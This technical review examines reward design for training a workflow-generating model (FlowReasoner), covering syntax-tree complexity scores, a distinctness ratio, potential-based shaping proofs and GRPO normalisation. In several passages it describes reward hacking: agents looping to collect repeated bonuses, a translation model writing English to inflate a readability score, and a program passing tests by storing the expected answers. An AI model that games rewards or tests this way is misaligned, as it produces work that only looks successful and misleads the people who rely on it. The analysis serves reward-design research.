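### Measuring complexity from a syntax tree

The complexity score comes from the workflow's abstract syntax tree, the structure that an interpreter or compiler builds when it reads a program. Each construct becomes a node, with its parts as branches. In Python, the line `x = generate(problem)` becomes an assignment with two branches, the name `x` and a function call, and the call branches into the names `generate` and `problem`. The tree has five nodes on three levels, not counting some bookkeeping that Python adds. It leaves out comments and spacing. A complexity score can count the nodes, measure the depth of the tree, or give extra weight to constructs such as loops and conditions.

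The tree captures how a program is written, which is only loosely related to what it does. Putting a line under `if True:` adds two nodes and one level without changing how the program runs. Changing a loop from `range(3)` to `range(300)` allows a hundred times as many calls to the worker but leaves the tree the same size. The workflows that Gao and colleagues print refer to most of their prompts by name, as in `prompt_custom.GENERATE_PROMPT`, so a page of careful instructions can look the same in the tree as a single word.

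Some of FlowReasoner's failures show that a complex workflow isn't necessarily thorough. To extract the links from a web page, one workflow called the worker six times: to analyse the problem, choose an algorithm, write the program, review it, rewrite it and explain it. It never used the test cases it had been given. Another workflow checked a program against at most three tests. If they all passed, it asked the worker to optimise the program and returned the new version without testing it. These examples don't establish why the answers were wrong, but scoring complexity by node count would raise both workflows' scores for steps of doubtful value.

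### The distinctness ratio

Gao and colleagues take their diversity measure from a study of wasted effort in reasoning models, *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The study observed that these models often solve a problem again after reaching an answer. When asked for the sum of 2 and 3, an open model called QwQ-32B-Preview gave 13 solutions in a single response. The researchers used GPT-4o to group the solutions by reasoning strategy, which gave seven strategies, including counting objects and checking by subtraction.

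The distinctness ratio measures how often the solution in a given position brings a new strategy:

$$\mathrm{Dis}^m=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tau_k^m$$

K is the number of responses that contain at least m solutions. The term τ is 1 if the m-th solution in response k uses a strategy not used earlier in that response, and 0 otherwise. If 100 responses have a third solution and 60 of those solutions use a new strategy, the ratio for the third position is 0.6. The ratio for the first position is always 1, because no solution comes before it.

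Chen, Xu and colleagues found that later solutions often repeated earlier ones. The second solution was especially likely to do so, because models tended to check their first answer by the same method. In more than 92% of responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct. The researchers wanted to remove the redundant solutions and used the ratio only as a measurement.

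They did try a related idea for choosing training examples. In one set of shortened responses, they kept a further solution only if it used a new strategy. In another, they kept the first two correct solutions, even if both used the same strategy. The model scored 91.8% on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, after training on the first set and 92.8% after training on the second. The difference is five problems, too few to show that selecting for distinct strategies did harm, but the result gives no reason to expect a benefit either.

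Because the ratio describes one position across many responses, it must be adapted to score a single workflow. One option is to use τ itself and give a round a score of 1 if its workflow differs in strategy from the earlier ones in the same trajectory. That would reward the model for abandoning a workflow that already passes every test. Another option is to compare workflows across the group in the same round, so that a trajectory could keep a good workflow as long as the others used different strategies. Both options need a way to decide when two workflows use the same strategy, and grouping programs may be harder than grouping solutions to school arithmetic.

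### Turning ten scores into an advantage

After pooled normalisation, Gao and colleagues compute the advantage as a weighted sum of the rewards from later rounds:

$$A_i=\sum_{\ell=T+1}^{L} k^{\ell}\,\tilde r_{i,\ell}$$

Here r̃ is the normalised reward of trajectory i in round ℓ, and L is the last round. The growth factor k is 1.1 and the threshold T is 3. With ten rounds, the weights are:

| Round | 1–3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
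|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 1.46 | 1.61 | 1.77 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 2.36 | 2.59 |

The sum excludes the scores of the first three rounds, and the last three rounds carry 51% of the total weight. This plausibly lets the model experiment early and judges it mainly on its final results. *MusaCoder* emphasises the first round instead and raises a concern about the time extra rounds take. That concern applies here too, since every round runs a workflow three times and each run may call the worker repeatedly.

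Gao and colleagues describe the advantage in terms of subsequent rewards, which suggests a reward-to-go. But the sum in the printed formula starts after round T, whatever round a token belongs to. Every token in the trajectory therefore gets the same advantage, and the ten scores are combined into one number, much as in outcome supervision with an unusual definition of the outcome.

The difference can determine whether training encourages or discourages a workflow. Suppose a trajectory's normalised rewards are −1 in round 4, +0.5 in round 10 and zero in between. The printed formula gives −1.46 + 1.30, or about −0.17, to every token, so training discourages the successful final workflow because of a bad one six rounds earlier. If the sum started at the token's own round, or at round 4 for earlier tokens, the first four rounds would still get −0.17, but rounds 5 to 10 would get +1.30. The software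 may well calculate it the second way, in which case the printed formula is just missing a condition.

Both versions share a problem with pooled normalisation, a baseline that is too low, and make it worse. Pooled rewards average zero over all ten rounds, but this sum leaves out the three rounds that usually score lowest and gives the most weight to those that usually score highest. In the extreme case where every trajectory improves by the same amount each round, no trajectory is better than another, yet the printed formula gives every token an advantage of about +9.1. In a real group, trajectories differ, which increases the standard deviation and shrinks this offset. As with ordinary pooling over a fixed number of rounds, the remaining offset mainly adds noise to the updates. Subtracting the group's mean from the final sums would remove most of it.

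### How much reinforcement learning added

Gao and colleagues tested the system on three sets of programming problems: BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries, and HumanEval and MBPP, which mostly ask for short Python functions. They report overall accuracy after each stage of training:

| Meta-agent | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
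| 7B | 78.89% | 80.53% | 1.64 points |
| 14B | 81.50% | 81.89% | 0.39 points |

The overall figures weight the three benchmarks unequally, and the weights suggest a test set of about 770 tasks, assuming 131 come from HumanEval (80% of its 164 problems, the share AFlow sets aside for testing). On that estimate, reinforcement learning helped the 7B model solve about 13 more tasks and the 14B model about three more. A gain of three tasks could easily be luck. The 7B model's gain is more believable, but training again with a different random seed might change it noticeably.

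In the much larger headline result, the 14B system beat o1-mini working alone by 10.52 points, which puts o1-mini at 71.37%. But the system was already 10.13 points ahead after imitation, so reinforcement learning with all three reward terms added less than 4% of the lead. For the 7B model, it added about 18%.

Changing the worker affected accuracy many times more than reinforcement learning did. When Gao and colleagues kept the trained 14B meta-agent but replaced o1-mini with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, accuracy fell from 63.53% to 52.67% on BigCodeBench and from 92.15% to 78.90% on MBPP. With that worker, the 7B meta-agent did slightly better on MBPP than the 14B one, at 80.40%. The researchers conclude that the designs transfer well between workers. The workflows do still run with the new worker, but much less accurately.

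These benchmarks are also poorly suited to showing the benefits of complex workflows. With o1-mini as the worker, the 14B system scored 97.26% on HumanEval, which leaves little room for improvement. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) counts 121 datasets used to evaluate 20 methods of generating workflows and classes 85 of them as tasks that one competent agent can answer in a single pass, including function-level coding. In its own comparison, which used the same untrained model and compute budget for both, multi-agent workflows did worse than a single agent on two sets of questions about documents: 40.5% against 48.0% on one and 33.0% against 38.0% on the other. On a version that the researchers had made harder, the workflows beat the single agent by 39.28 points. A complexity bonus could therefore be useless on HumanEval but valuable on harder tasks, and FlowReasoner's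 results would not show the difference.

Later work provides little independent confirmation of FlowReasoner's results. *RobustFlow* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied whether workflow generators produce the same structure when a user rephrases a request. It reports that FlowReasoner's task performance was 6.92 points above the 87.79 of Xu and colleagues' own system, which implies a score of 94.71. That is exactly the average of the HumanEval and MBPP scores that Gao and colleagues published for the 14B model with o1-mini, so it was probably copied from their paper. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their worker. With that model, FlowReasoner's published scores on the two benchmarks average 88.40, only 0.61 points above Xu and colleagues' system.

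### What the missing comparisons would settle

Gao and colleagues do not report an ablation that removes one of the two bonuses and leaves everything else unchanged, so the accuracy gains can only be attributed to the reinforcement learning stage as a whole. The bonuses might have helped a lot, made no difference, or cancelled part of a larger gain from rewarding the pass rate.

The description of FlowReasoner also omits the weights on the three terms, so it fits very different training objectives. Suppose the complexity and pass-rate scores both run from 0 to 1, and the date task has ten tests. If complexity has a tenth of the weight of the pass rate, the largest possible difference in complexity changes the reward only as much as passing one more test. If the weights are equal, an elaborate program that fails every test can receive as much reward as a very simple one that passes them all.

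Even the direction of the complexity term is unclear. Adding the score would favour larger programs, while subtracting it would favour smaller ones. Designers of workflow systems have reasons for both. MaAS, the strongest competing system in FlowReasoner's tests, penalises the cost of running a workflow (*Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet*, 2025). But Xu and colleagues worry that compact workflows do well on standard tests while leaving out verification and error handling that might matter elsewhere.

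The descriptions of the third term also conflict. Gao and colleagues reward diversity in the method, but their abstract and conclusion list performance, complexity and efficiency, as does the abstract of the version presented at a workshop of the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference. This may be because Chen, Xu and colleagues also define a "process efficiency", the share of a response's tokens spent on solutions with new strategies, which was 35.8% in the example of 2 plus 3. Someone borrowing the idea could reasonably call it either efficiency or diversity, but the incentives differ. A response with just one solution has a process efficiency of 100%, so rewarding that measure can discourage further attempts, including original ones.

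The paper links to a code repository, which would be the natural place to look for answers to these questions. However, when Xu and colleagues tested robustness, which required running each system's full pipeline, they compared only AFlow and two other systems that they called "fully open-source". They left out FlowReasoner, which suggests that they could not run all of it.

FlowReasoner shows that a model can be trained by reinforcement learning with all three reward terms and be at least as accurate as before. This is useful to know because bonuses of this kind could have caused an obvious collapse. Measuring their separate effects would take at least four versions of the training run: pass rate alone, pass rate with each bonus separately, and all three together. Each version would need several random seeds because the gains are small. The runs should also record the size and variety of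 the workflows, since a bonus could change both without affecting accuracy.

The MaAS paper includes a simple comparison of this kind for its cost penalty. Removing the penalty barely changed accuracy, which rose from 92.85% to 92.94% on HumanEval and fell from 51.82% to 51.19% on MATH, a set of competition problems. But the cost per query rose by 37% on HumanEval and 49% on MATH. A table of accuracies alone would not have shown this effect, and the penalty would have looked irrelevant.

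## When an added reward term changes which behaviour is best

Gao and colleagues did not publish the weights on FlowReasoner's three reward terms, and the weight on complexity can determine which program earns the highest reward. Suppose the model can write either of two programs for the date task. One is correct and simple, with a task score of 1.0 and a complexity of 0.2. The other is elaborate and passes eight of the ten tests, with a task score of 0.8 and a complexity of 0.9. If the reward is the task score plus w times the complexity, the totals are 1.0 + 0.2w and 0.8 + 0.9w. The worse program earns more when 0.7w is greater than 0.2, or when w is above about 0.29. Better training would not fix this, because a model that maximised the reward perfectly would always write the worse program.

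A weight below 0.1 avoids this, because complexity then counts for less than one test and can only decide between finished programs that pass the same number of tests. When the task score is something like running speed, the difference between two programs can be arbitrarily small, so a bonus of any size could reverse the ranking of some pair.

### Bonuses that the model can collect repeatedly

With several rounds, the model may be able to collect a bonus more than once. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied reward functions that language models wrote for other learning agents. They point out that a bonus at every step can favour longer trajectories or delay the finish. A one-time bonus can't accumulate, but it can still change which trajectory the reward favours, as in the example of the two programs.

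Rewarding progress without penalising its reversal creates a different problem. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each move in the right direction adds 3. A step forward then gives +2 and a step back −1, so the agent can gain 1 each time it goes back and forth, without limit. A model that received a bonus for every increase in complexity could do the same by repeatedly padding its program and stripping it down.

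The remedy is to subtract 3 from the reward for each step back. A step forward and a step back then total −2, the same as without the bonus, so repeating the loop no longer increases the total reward.

### The potential-based form and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The state is everything that the future can depend on, which for a language model includes the whole text so far. When the model moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds

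$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the task reward, where γ is the discount on later rewards. The theorem holds that the policies that are best with this term are exactly the ones that are best without it, whatever the potential function. If there is no discount, the task must eventually reach an end state from which no further reward is possible, and the potential there must be zero.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof for trajectories of finite length. Suppose a trajectory visits the states s₀ to s_N and earns a total task reward of U. With the extra term, the total is

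$$U_\Phi=\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=U+\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate state's potential appears twice in the sum, added when the model arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Both terms carry the same discount, so they cancel, leaving only the terms for the first and last states. Φ(s₀) is fixed before the model acts. If Φ(s_N) is zero, the total for every trajectory from the same start shifts by the same amount. The average total of every policy also shifts equally, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

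The discount in F has to match the one used in training. If training discounts by 0.9 per round but the added reward is the plain difference in potential, a rise of 0.7 followed by a fall of 0.7 in the next round gives a net reward of 0.70 − 0.63 = 0.07, so going in circles is rewarded again.

Ng and colleagues also showed that only potential-based terms are safe without further knowledge of the task. Any other term that depends on the state, the action and the next state changes the best policy in at least one task. But Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that any non-trivial environment also has safe terms that aren't potential-based. For example, a bonus too small to close the gap between the best policy and the next best would be safe.

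### The end of the trajectory

Grześ shows that shaping can change which behaviour is best when the final potential isn't zero. In his example, the agent chooses between two end states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a start with zero potential, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the end state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10, and almost every discount used in practice is far above that.

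Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping term on the last step, but this only moves the problem back by one state, because nothing then cancels the potential of the second-to-last state. The solution is to keep the term and set the final potential to zero, so that the last step subtracts the potential the agent has built up. This also applies when a step limit cuts a trajectory short. The same state can have a potential of zero in a trajectory that stops there and its usual potential in one that continues.

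For language models, this condition matters all the time, since most trajectories end after a handful of rounds and end in very different programs.

### Applying the theorem to complexity

Suppose the potential is w times the complexity of the current program, and zero before the model has written one. Over three rounds, the elaborate program's complexity grows from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9, while the simple program's stays at 0.2. As before, the final elaborate program earns a task score of 0.8 and the final simple program earns 1.0. Later rewards are not discounted.

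| How the bonus is paid | Elaborate trajectory | Simple trajectory | Weight above which the worse program wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity in every round | 1.8w | 0.6w | 0.17 |
| Change in complexity | 0.9w | 0.2w | 0.29 |
| Change in complexity, with the final level taken back | 0 | 0 | None |

Rewarding the change in complexity prevents the model from being rewarded repeatedly for the same complexity. But the changes add up to the final level, so the bonus is equivalent to a single reward for the last program's complexity, with the same threshold of 0.29 as before. The Delta method for step scores also relies on differences that cancel when summed. Only the last row of the table satisfies the theorem's conditions, and in that row the bonus adds nothing to either total.

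A complexity term added as potential-based shaping has little effect. If the advantage is the reward-to-go, shaping only subtracts a baseline, the potential of the state before the round. This baseline reduces noise if the potential predicts the reward still to come, but otherwise it may add noise. Complexity might predict that reward only weakly. A designer who wants more elaborate programs for their own sake therefore has to accept a reward term that can change which behaviour is best.

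The theorem's guarantee does not hold if each round's advantage uses only that round's reward, as in Du and colleagues' sketching system, because the added terms cancel only when summed over rounds. Training would encourage every round that adds complexity and discourage the last one, where the earlier bonuses are all subtracted.

The bonus that Kumar and colleagues used for self-correction also rewards a change, here in correctness, with no deduction at the end. With its weight α set to 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one gets a total reward of 3, while two right answers get 2 even if the first is rewarded as well. The bonus therefore also changes which behaviour is best, because a model that could reliably answer wrongly and then correct itself would get the most reward.

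### Potentials that change over time or depend on the action

A learned scorer may change during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this does not change which behaviour is best if the software uses each state's potential as it was at the time of the visit. The amount added on arrival is then subtracted on departure, so the two cancel even if the potential never settles. If the software instead scored a program at 0.5 on arrival and rescored it at 0.3 on departure, 0.2 would be left over. Their proof uses infinite sequences, which have no last state, but Grześ notes that the terminal condition also applies to changing potentials.

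Potentials that depend on the action are more troublesome because the term left over from the start of the sum becomes −Φ(s₀, a₀), which differs between the agent's possible actions. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) explains that the agent must add this potential back to its estimate of each action's value before choosing. A language model trained by policy gradient produces probabilities directly, so it has no such estimates to correct.

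In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning a potential whose changes reproduce any advice the designer supplies, so that the designer need not express the advice as a potential. They argued that if the potential starts at zero, the agent has nothing to add back. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this is wrong because the agent must add back the potential's current value, not its initial one. The learned potential approaches the negative of all the advice still to come, so subtracting it has the same effect as adding the advice to the reward as an ordinary bonus. The original experiments did not reveal the problem because they tested only good advice.

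Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that stopped the added reward from changing which behaviour is best, but good advice then no longer sped up learning. They recommend a simpler method, which biases the agent towards the advice at first and gradually reduces the bias to zero. A designer could fade out a complexity bonus in the same way, provided enough training remains afterwards to undo its effects. But if an elaborate program and a simple one both pass every test, the task reward does not discourage elaboration that the model learned early on.

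### Why distinctness does not fit directly

The basic theorem attaches a potential to a state, but distinctness is a relation between outputs. If the comparison is with earlier rounds of the same trajectory, the designer can solve this by treating the full transcript as the state. The potential could be the number of different strategies tried so far, so that each new one earns a bonus of 1. The final step would then have to subtract the whole count. Forbes and colleagues describe a general version, which gives bonuses as they arise and subtracts the accumulated total at the end. It works as long as no bonus depends on actions the agent takes later.

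A bonus based on a comparison with other trajectories in the group is harder to accommodate. Suppose a program that uses regular expressions earns a bonus because the other attempts used a date library. The same program would earn nothing if the others had also used regular expressions, so its own transcript isn't enough to determine the bonus. The average bonus depends on how often the current policy uses each method, and a rare method's large bonus shrinks as training makes the method common.

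A group bonus creates a different kind of objective from the one in the theorem. When each trajectory has a fixed reward, a policy's average reward is a weighted average of those rewards, so no mixture of trajectories can beat the best single one. A group bonus can make a mixture better than any single method, which is usually why designers add it. They could treat the other attempts as external conditions, add the distinctness score at each visit and subtract it at the end, but then the bonus would total zero and the preference for a mixture would disappear.

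### A claim of invariance for a reasoning bonus

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim policy invariance for a bonus that is meant to have a lasting effect. They trained a model to score the quality of written reasoning, including whether it is well organised and free of redundant checks. They use the score q, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, only when the final answer is correct:

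$$r=r_v\,(1-\alpha+\alpha q)$$

Here r_v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.2. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, and a correct one gets between 0.8 and 1. According to the paper's theorem, this reward preserves the set of policies that are optimal for correctness alone.

A simple case contradicts this. Two correct solutions with quality scores of 0.3 and 0.9 both earn 1 under the original reward, so a policy that always gives the first solution is optimal. Under the new reward they earn 0.86 and 0.98, so that policy is no longer optimal.

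Zhang and colleagues' proof that the bonus doesn't change which behaviour is best fails at the terminal condition. They write the bonus as a sum of changes in potential, but after the intermediate terms cancel, they keep the potential of the complete response, which is the quality bonus itself. Setting that potential to zero would restore invariance but also remove the bonus. Their potential also includes whether the final answer is correct. Halfway through a solution, this usually depends on what the model writes next, so the potential isn't a function of the current state.

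A weaker claim holds for questions with a fixed check. If the model can produce at least one response that passes, the best policy under the new reward gives only correct responses, and among these only the ones with the highest quality score. The bonus narrows the set of optimal policies without admitting wrong answers, which is arguably what Zhang and colleagues wanted.

Even this doesn't hold for imperfect policies. A policy that is correct 90% of the time with a quality score of 0.1 earns an average reward of 0.738, less than the 0.792 earned by a policy that is correct 80% of the time with a quality score of 0.95. With α at 0.2, the gate still prevents a policy from earning more than another if its success rate is less than 80% of the other's. Zhang and colleagues report that the bonus improved average accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points over training on correctness alone, which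 is evidence in its favour whether or not the theorem holds.

### When the optimum is supposed to change

Changing the optimum is sometimes desirable. A user who asks for ten story ideas wants ten different ones, and a system that samples several programs and keeps one that passes can benefit if they fail in different ways. If variety is part of the goal, a reward that ignores it is incomplete, and an added term that preserves that reward's optimum would not correct the problem.

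GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that diversity is best understood as a rational response to uncertainty about the reward. A request may leave the user's preferences open, or a learned scorer may be wrong in unknown ways, so committing to one kind of answer is risky.

They also criticise how the usual bonuses rank suboptimal policies. Suppose answers A and B are both right, C is wrong, and the system draws two samples. An answer earns a reward only if it is right and the other sample is different. The best policy splits its answers evenly between A and B, as intended. But a policy that gives A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time is always right and scores only 0.095 per answer, while one that picks A, B and C equally often is wrong a third of the time and scores 0.44. Training could therefore produce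 many wrong answers on the way to the optimum, or stop at a policy that still gives them.

Their alternative replaces the single reward function with a probability distribution over several. The model produces n answers, and the objective is the best answer's score under each reward function, averaged over the distribution. Suppose the user is equally likely to want A or B, and n is 2. Always answering A scores 0.5. Choosing each answer at random from A and B scores 0.75, because at least one of the two is the wanted answer three times in four. Giving a fifth of the probability to C, which nobody wants, and splitting the rest evenly between A and B lowers the score to 0.64, so the objective rewards variety only among answers the user might want.

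GX-Chen and colleagues consider m equally likely reward functions, each accepting a single, different answer. They prove that when a policy samples at least two answers and only the best one counts, the unique best policy gives each of the m answers with probability 1/m. This result requires both uncertainty about the reward function and scoring by the best sample. With one known reward function, some policy that always gives the same answer is optimal even when only the best sample counts.

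The argument is good, but the designer now faces the difficult choice of which reward functions are plausible and how likely each one is, instead of how to measure the difference between two answers. For the date task, the ten tests may leave little uncertainty about the reward function. If so, variety needs another justification, such as finding solutions that the model would otherwise miss. The analysis also covers only single answers, not trajectories with several rounds.

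### What invariance leaves open

Even a term that satisfies every condition may not help the model learn. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) point out that the 1999 theorem does not specify which potential to use, and that a poor choice can hinder training. Ng and colleagues suggested using the best achievable future reward from each state, which would make learning easy but requires knowing the solution. Adamczyk and colleagues instead use the agent's current estimate of that reward, multiplied by a scale factor. Their convergence proof allows positive factors only up to (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 when γ is 0.99. Across 40 Atari games, a factor of about 2 worked best overall, far above the range the proof covers.

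The size of the potential can matter in practice even though the theorem allows any size. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, train a potential from a vision-language model's judgements of which of two images is closer to the goal. They expect errors in these judgements to slow learning without changing the optimum. They also cap the potential at 0.9 when the goal is worth 1, so the step that reaches the goal always earns a positive reward. With a potential of 5 just before the goal, that step would earn −4. The total reward for the episode would still be correct, but an agent that had not yet learned to credit the earlier gains could learn to avoid finishing.

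Forbes and colleagues tested three invariant methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which an agent has to explore for a long time before it scores. None did better than an ordinary exploration bonus with no guarantee of invariance. Wang and colleagues had language models write shaping rewards, also without that guarantee, and revise them after short trial runs. On a puzzle in which an agent must find a key and unlock a door, these rewards raised the success rate from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6%. When an agent almost never reaches the goal by chance, a bonus that slightly distorts the objective can be much better than none.

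Real training also departs from the conditions assumed in the proofs. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) treats these guarantees as conditional when a system reuses old experience, learns from a critic's own predictions or normalises rewards. GRPO normalises rewards within every group. Even when the guarantees hold, they preserve whatever behaviour the task reward favours, intended or not. A program that passes all ten tests by storing the ten expected answers is among the best programs before shaping and remains so afterwards.

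## How a small bonus behaves when it is normalised together with the task reward

GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, so a bonus's influence on the update depends on how much the task reward varies in that group. Even a bonus with a weight of 0.1, added to a task reward that runs from 0 to 1, can have a large influence when the task reward barely varies.

Suppose four attempts at the date task all fail and get a task reward of 0. Their distinctness scores are 0.50, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.50, so their total rewards are 0.050, 0.052, 0.048 and 0.050. The standard deviation is 0.0014, which makes the advantages 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0. Two successes and two failures without a bonus would get advantages of ±1, so the bonus alone produces an update of comparable size. That update raises the probability of one failed program and lowers that of another because their distinctness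 scores, which may be mostly noise, differ by 0.04.

Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the general formula for a group whose task rewards are all equal:

$$A_i=\frac{b_i-\bar b}{s_b+\varepsilon/\lambda}$$

Here b is the bonus before weighting, b̄ and s_b are its mean and standard deviation in the group, and λ is its weight. The constant ε, one millionth in their software, prevents division by zero. λ appears only in the term with ε, so it has almost no effect. In the example, the designer would have to lower λ from 0.1 to about 0.00007 to halve the advantages.

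Gwak and Ritter trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 30 competition problems without using the answers. The model earned a reward for agreeing with the majority of its eight attempts, plus a small bonus based on how its uncertainty varied over the solution. When all eight attempts agree, they earn the same agreement reward, so any advantages come only from the bonus, even if the shared answer is wrong. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 25.5% without a bonus, 26.0% with random numbers as the bonus and 27.6% with the real one. The confidence interval for the difference in accuracy between the real and random bonuses included zero.

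### When the bonus takes over and when it vanishes

In a group with both successes and failures, the same bonus has almost no effect. Suppose the task rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0 and the distinctness scores are 0.50, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.50. The standard deviation of the totals is about 0.5, so the more distinct of the two successes gets an advantage only 0.004 higher than the other. The same difference in distinctness changes the advantage about 350 times as much in the tied group.

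The probability of a tie depends on the task's difficulty. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, *DSDR* (2026) gives the probability that all G attempts have the same outcome as p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, that is under 1% when p is 0.5 but 66% when p is 0.05 or 0.95. The bonus therefore has the most influence on tasks that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves, and its influence changes as the model improves.

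With several rounds, per-round normalisation makes ties more likely, because the attempts need to match only in that round. If all four third-round programs pass eight tests, the distinctness scores above again produce advantages of ±1.41. Pooled normalisation also includes the variation between rounds, so with a pooled standard deviation of 0.29, as in the earlier example of attempts A and B, the same scores would change the normalised rewards by only 0.007.

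FlowReasoner uses pooled normalisation, so its bonuses alone determine the normalised reward only if the pass rate is the same in every round of every trajectory in the group. In such a group, the weight on the pass rate has no effect, and only the ratio of the complexity weight to the diversity weight matters. Even if Gao, Liu and colleagues had published the weights, readers would still need to know how often such groups occurred.

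### Rewards that vary the most

The rewards that vary most within a group have the most influence, and ties are the extreme case of this. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that in a very large group with uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98.

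In one experiment, models were trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by writing a simplified sentence entirely in English, and received a readability score of 0.99. A separate judge model preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

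To remedy this, Ichihara and colleagues normalised each reward separately and added the results. Accuracy then rose slightly to 0.66, readability rose to 0.69, and the judge preferred the trained model 68.8% of the time.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that the total can also have a small standard deviation when the individual rewards vary a lot but offset each other. Suppose one program scores 1 for correctness and 0 for brevity, and another scores 0 and 0.98. Their totals differ by only 0.02, but GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1. If the second program's brevity score were 1.02, the advantages would be −1 and +1.

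### Leaving out the division

A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the tied group, the most distinct attempt then gets an advantage of 0.002, so the bonus keeps the small weight its designer gave it.

With a single reward, keeping or removing the division seems to matter little. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model trained for 80 steps on school mathematics reached 52.6% accuracy with the standard method. Without the division, and with a different correction for length, it reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also found no clear gain or loss in the ability to answer. It removed the division because its rewards depend on how confident a model should be before it answers, and the division can erase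 that information in groups with only one or two different reward values. Increasing the group size from 8 to 16 did not solve the problem.

Removing the division only prevents the bonus from growing when the other rewards are equal across the group. A high-variance reward can still dominate within a group, because GRPO divides all the terms by the same number. In Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiment, the Llama model trained without the division still reached a readability score of 0.77 while its accuracy fell to 0.63.

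Some systems, including another variant called DAPO, skip groups in which every reward is equal (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). With a bonus, the total rewards are almost never exactly equal, so the software would have to check the task reward alone to skip the tied group above.

### GDPO: normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, developed a method at the chip company NVIDIA that normalises each reward separately within the group, applies the designer's weights, and adds the results:

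$$A_j=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j}-\mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

Here j is the attempt, k is the kind of reward, and w_k is its weight. GDPO then normalises these sums again across the whole batch, which contains groups for many different tasks.

The GDPO paper's main argument is that GRPO gives identical advantages to different combinations of rewards. With two attempts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, GRPO assigns −0.71 and +0.71 whether the attempts' total rewards are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 (using the sample standard deviation). Before the batch step, GDPO assigns ±1.41 when one attempt earns both rewards and the other earns neither, and ±0.71 when the attempts differ in only one reward.

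They also claim that GDPO can distinguish attempts with equal totals, but their example does not work. In it, three attempts earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so each total is 1. The normalised values of the two rewards are opposites, so with equal weights every advantage is still zero.

For a small bonus, the more important difference is that GRPO applies the weight before normalisation, which can cancel it, whereas GDPO applies it afterwards. The following table shows the bonus's effect in the two groups of four. For the mixed group, this is the difference in advantage between the two successes.

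| Method | Tied group, most distinct attempt | Mixed group, difference between successes |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.41 | 0.004 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| GDPO before the batch step | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.002 | 0.003 |

GDPO makes the bonus ten times weaker in the tied group but about 35 times stronger in the mixed group. A weight of 0.1 now gives the bonus roughly a tenth of the task reward's influence, however little the distinctness scores vary. This is useful if the score's scale is arbitrary, but it amplifies noise, as per-round normalisation does.

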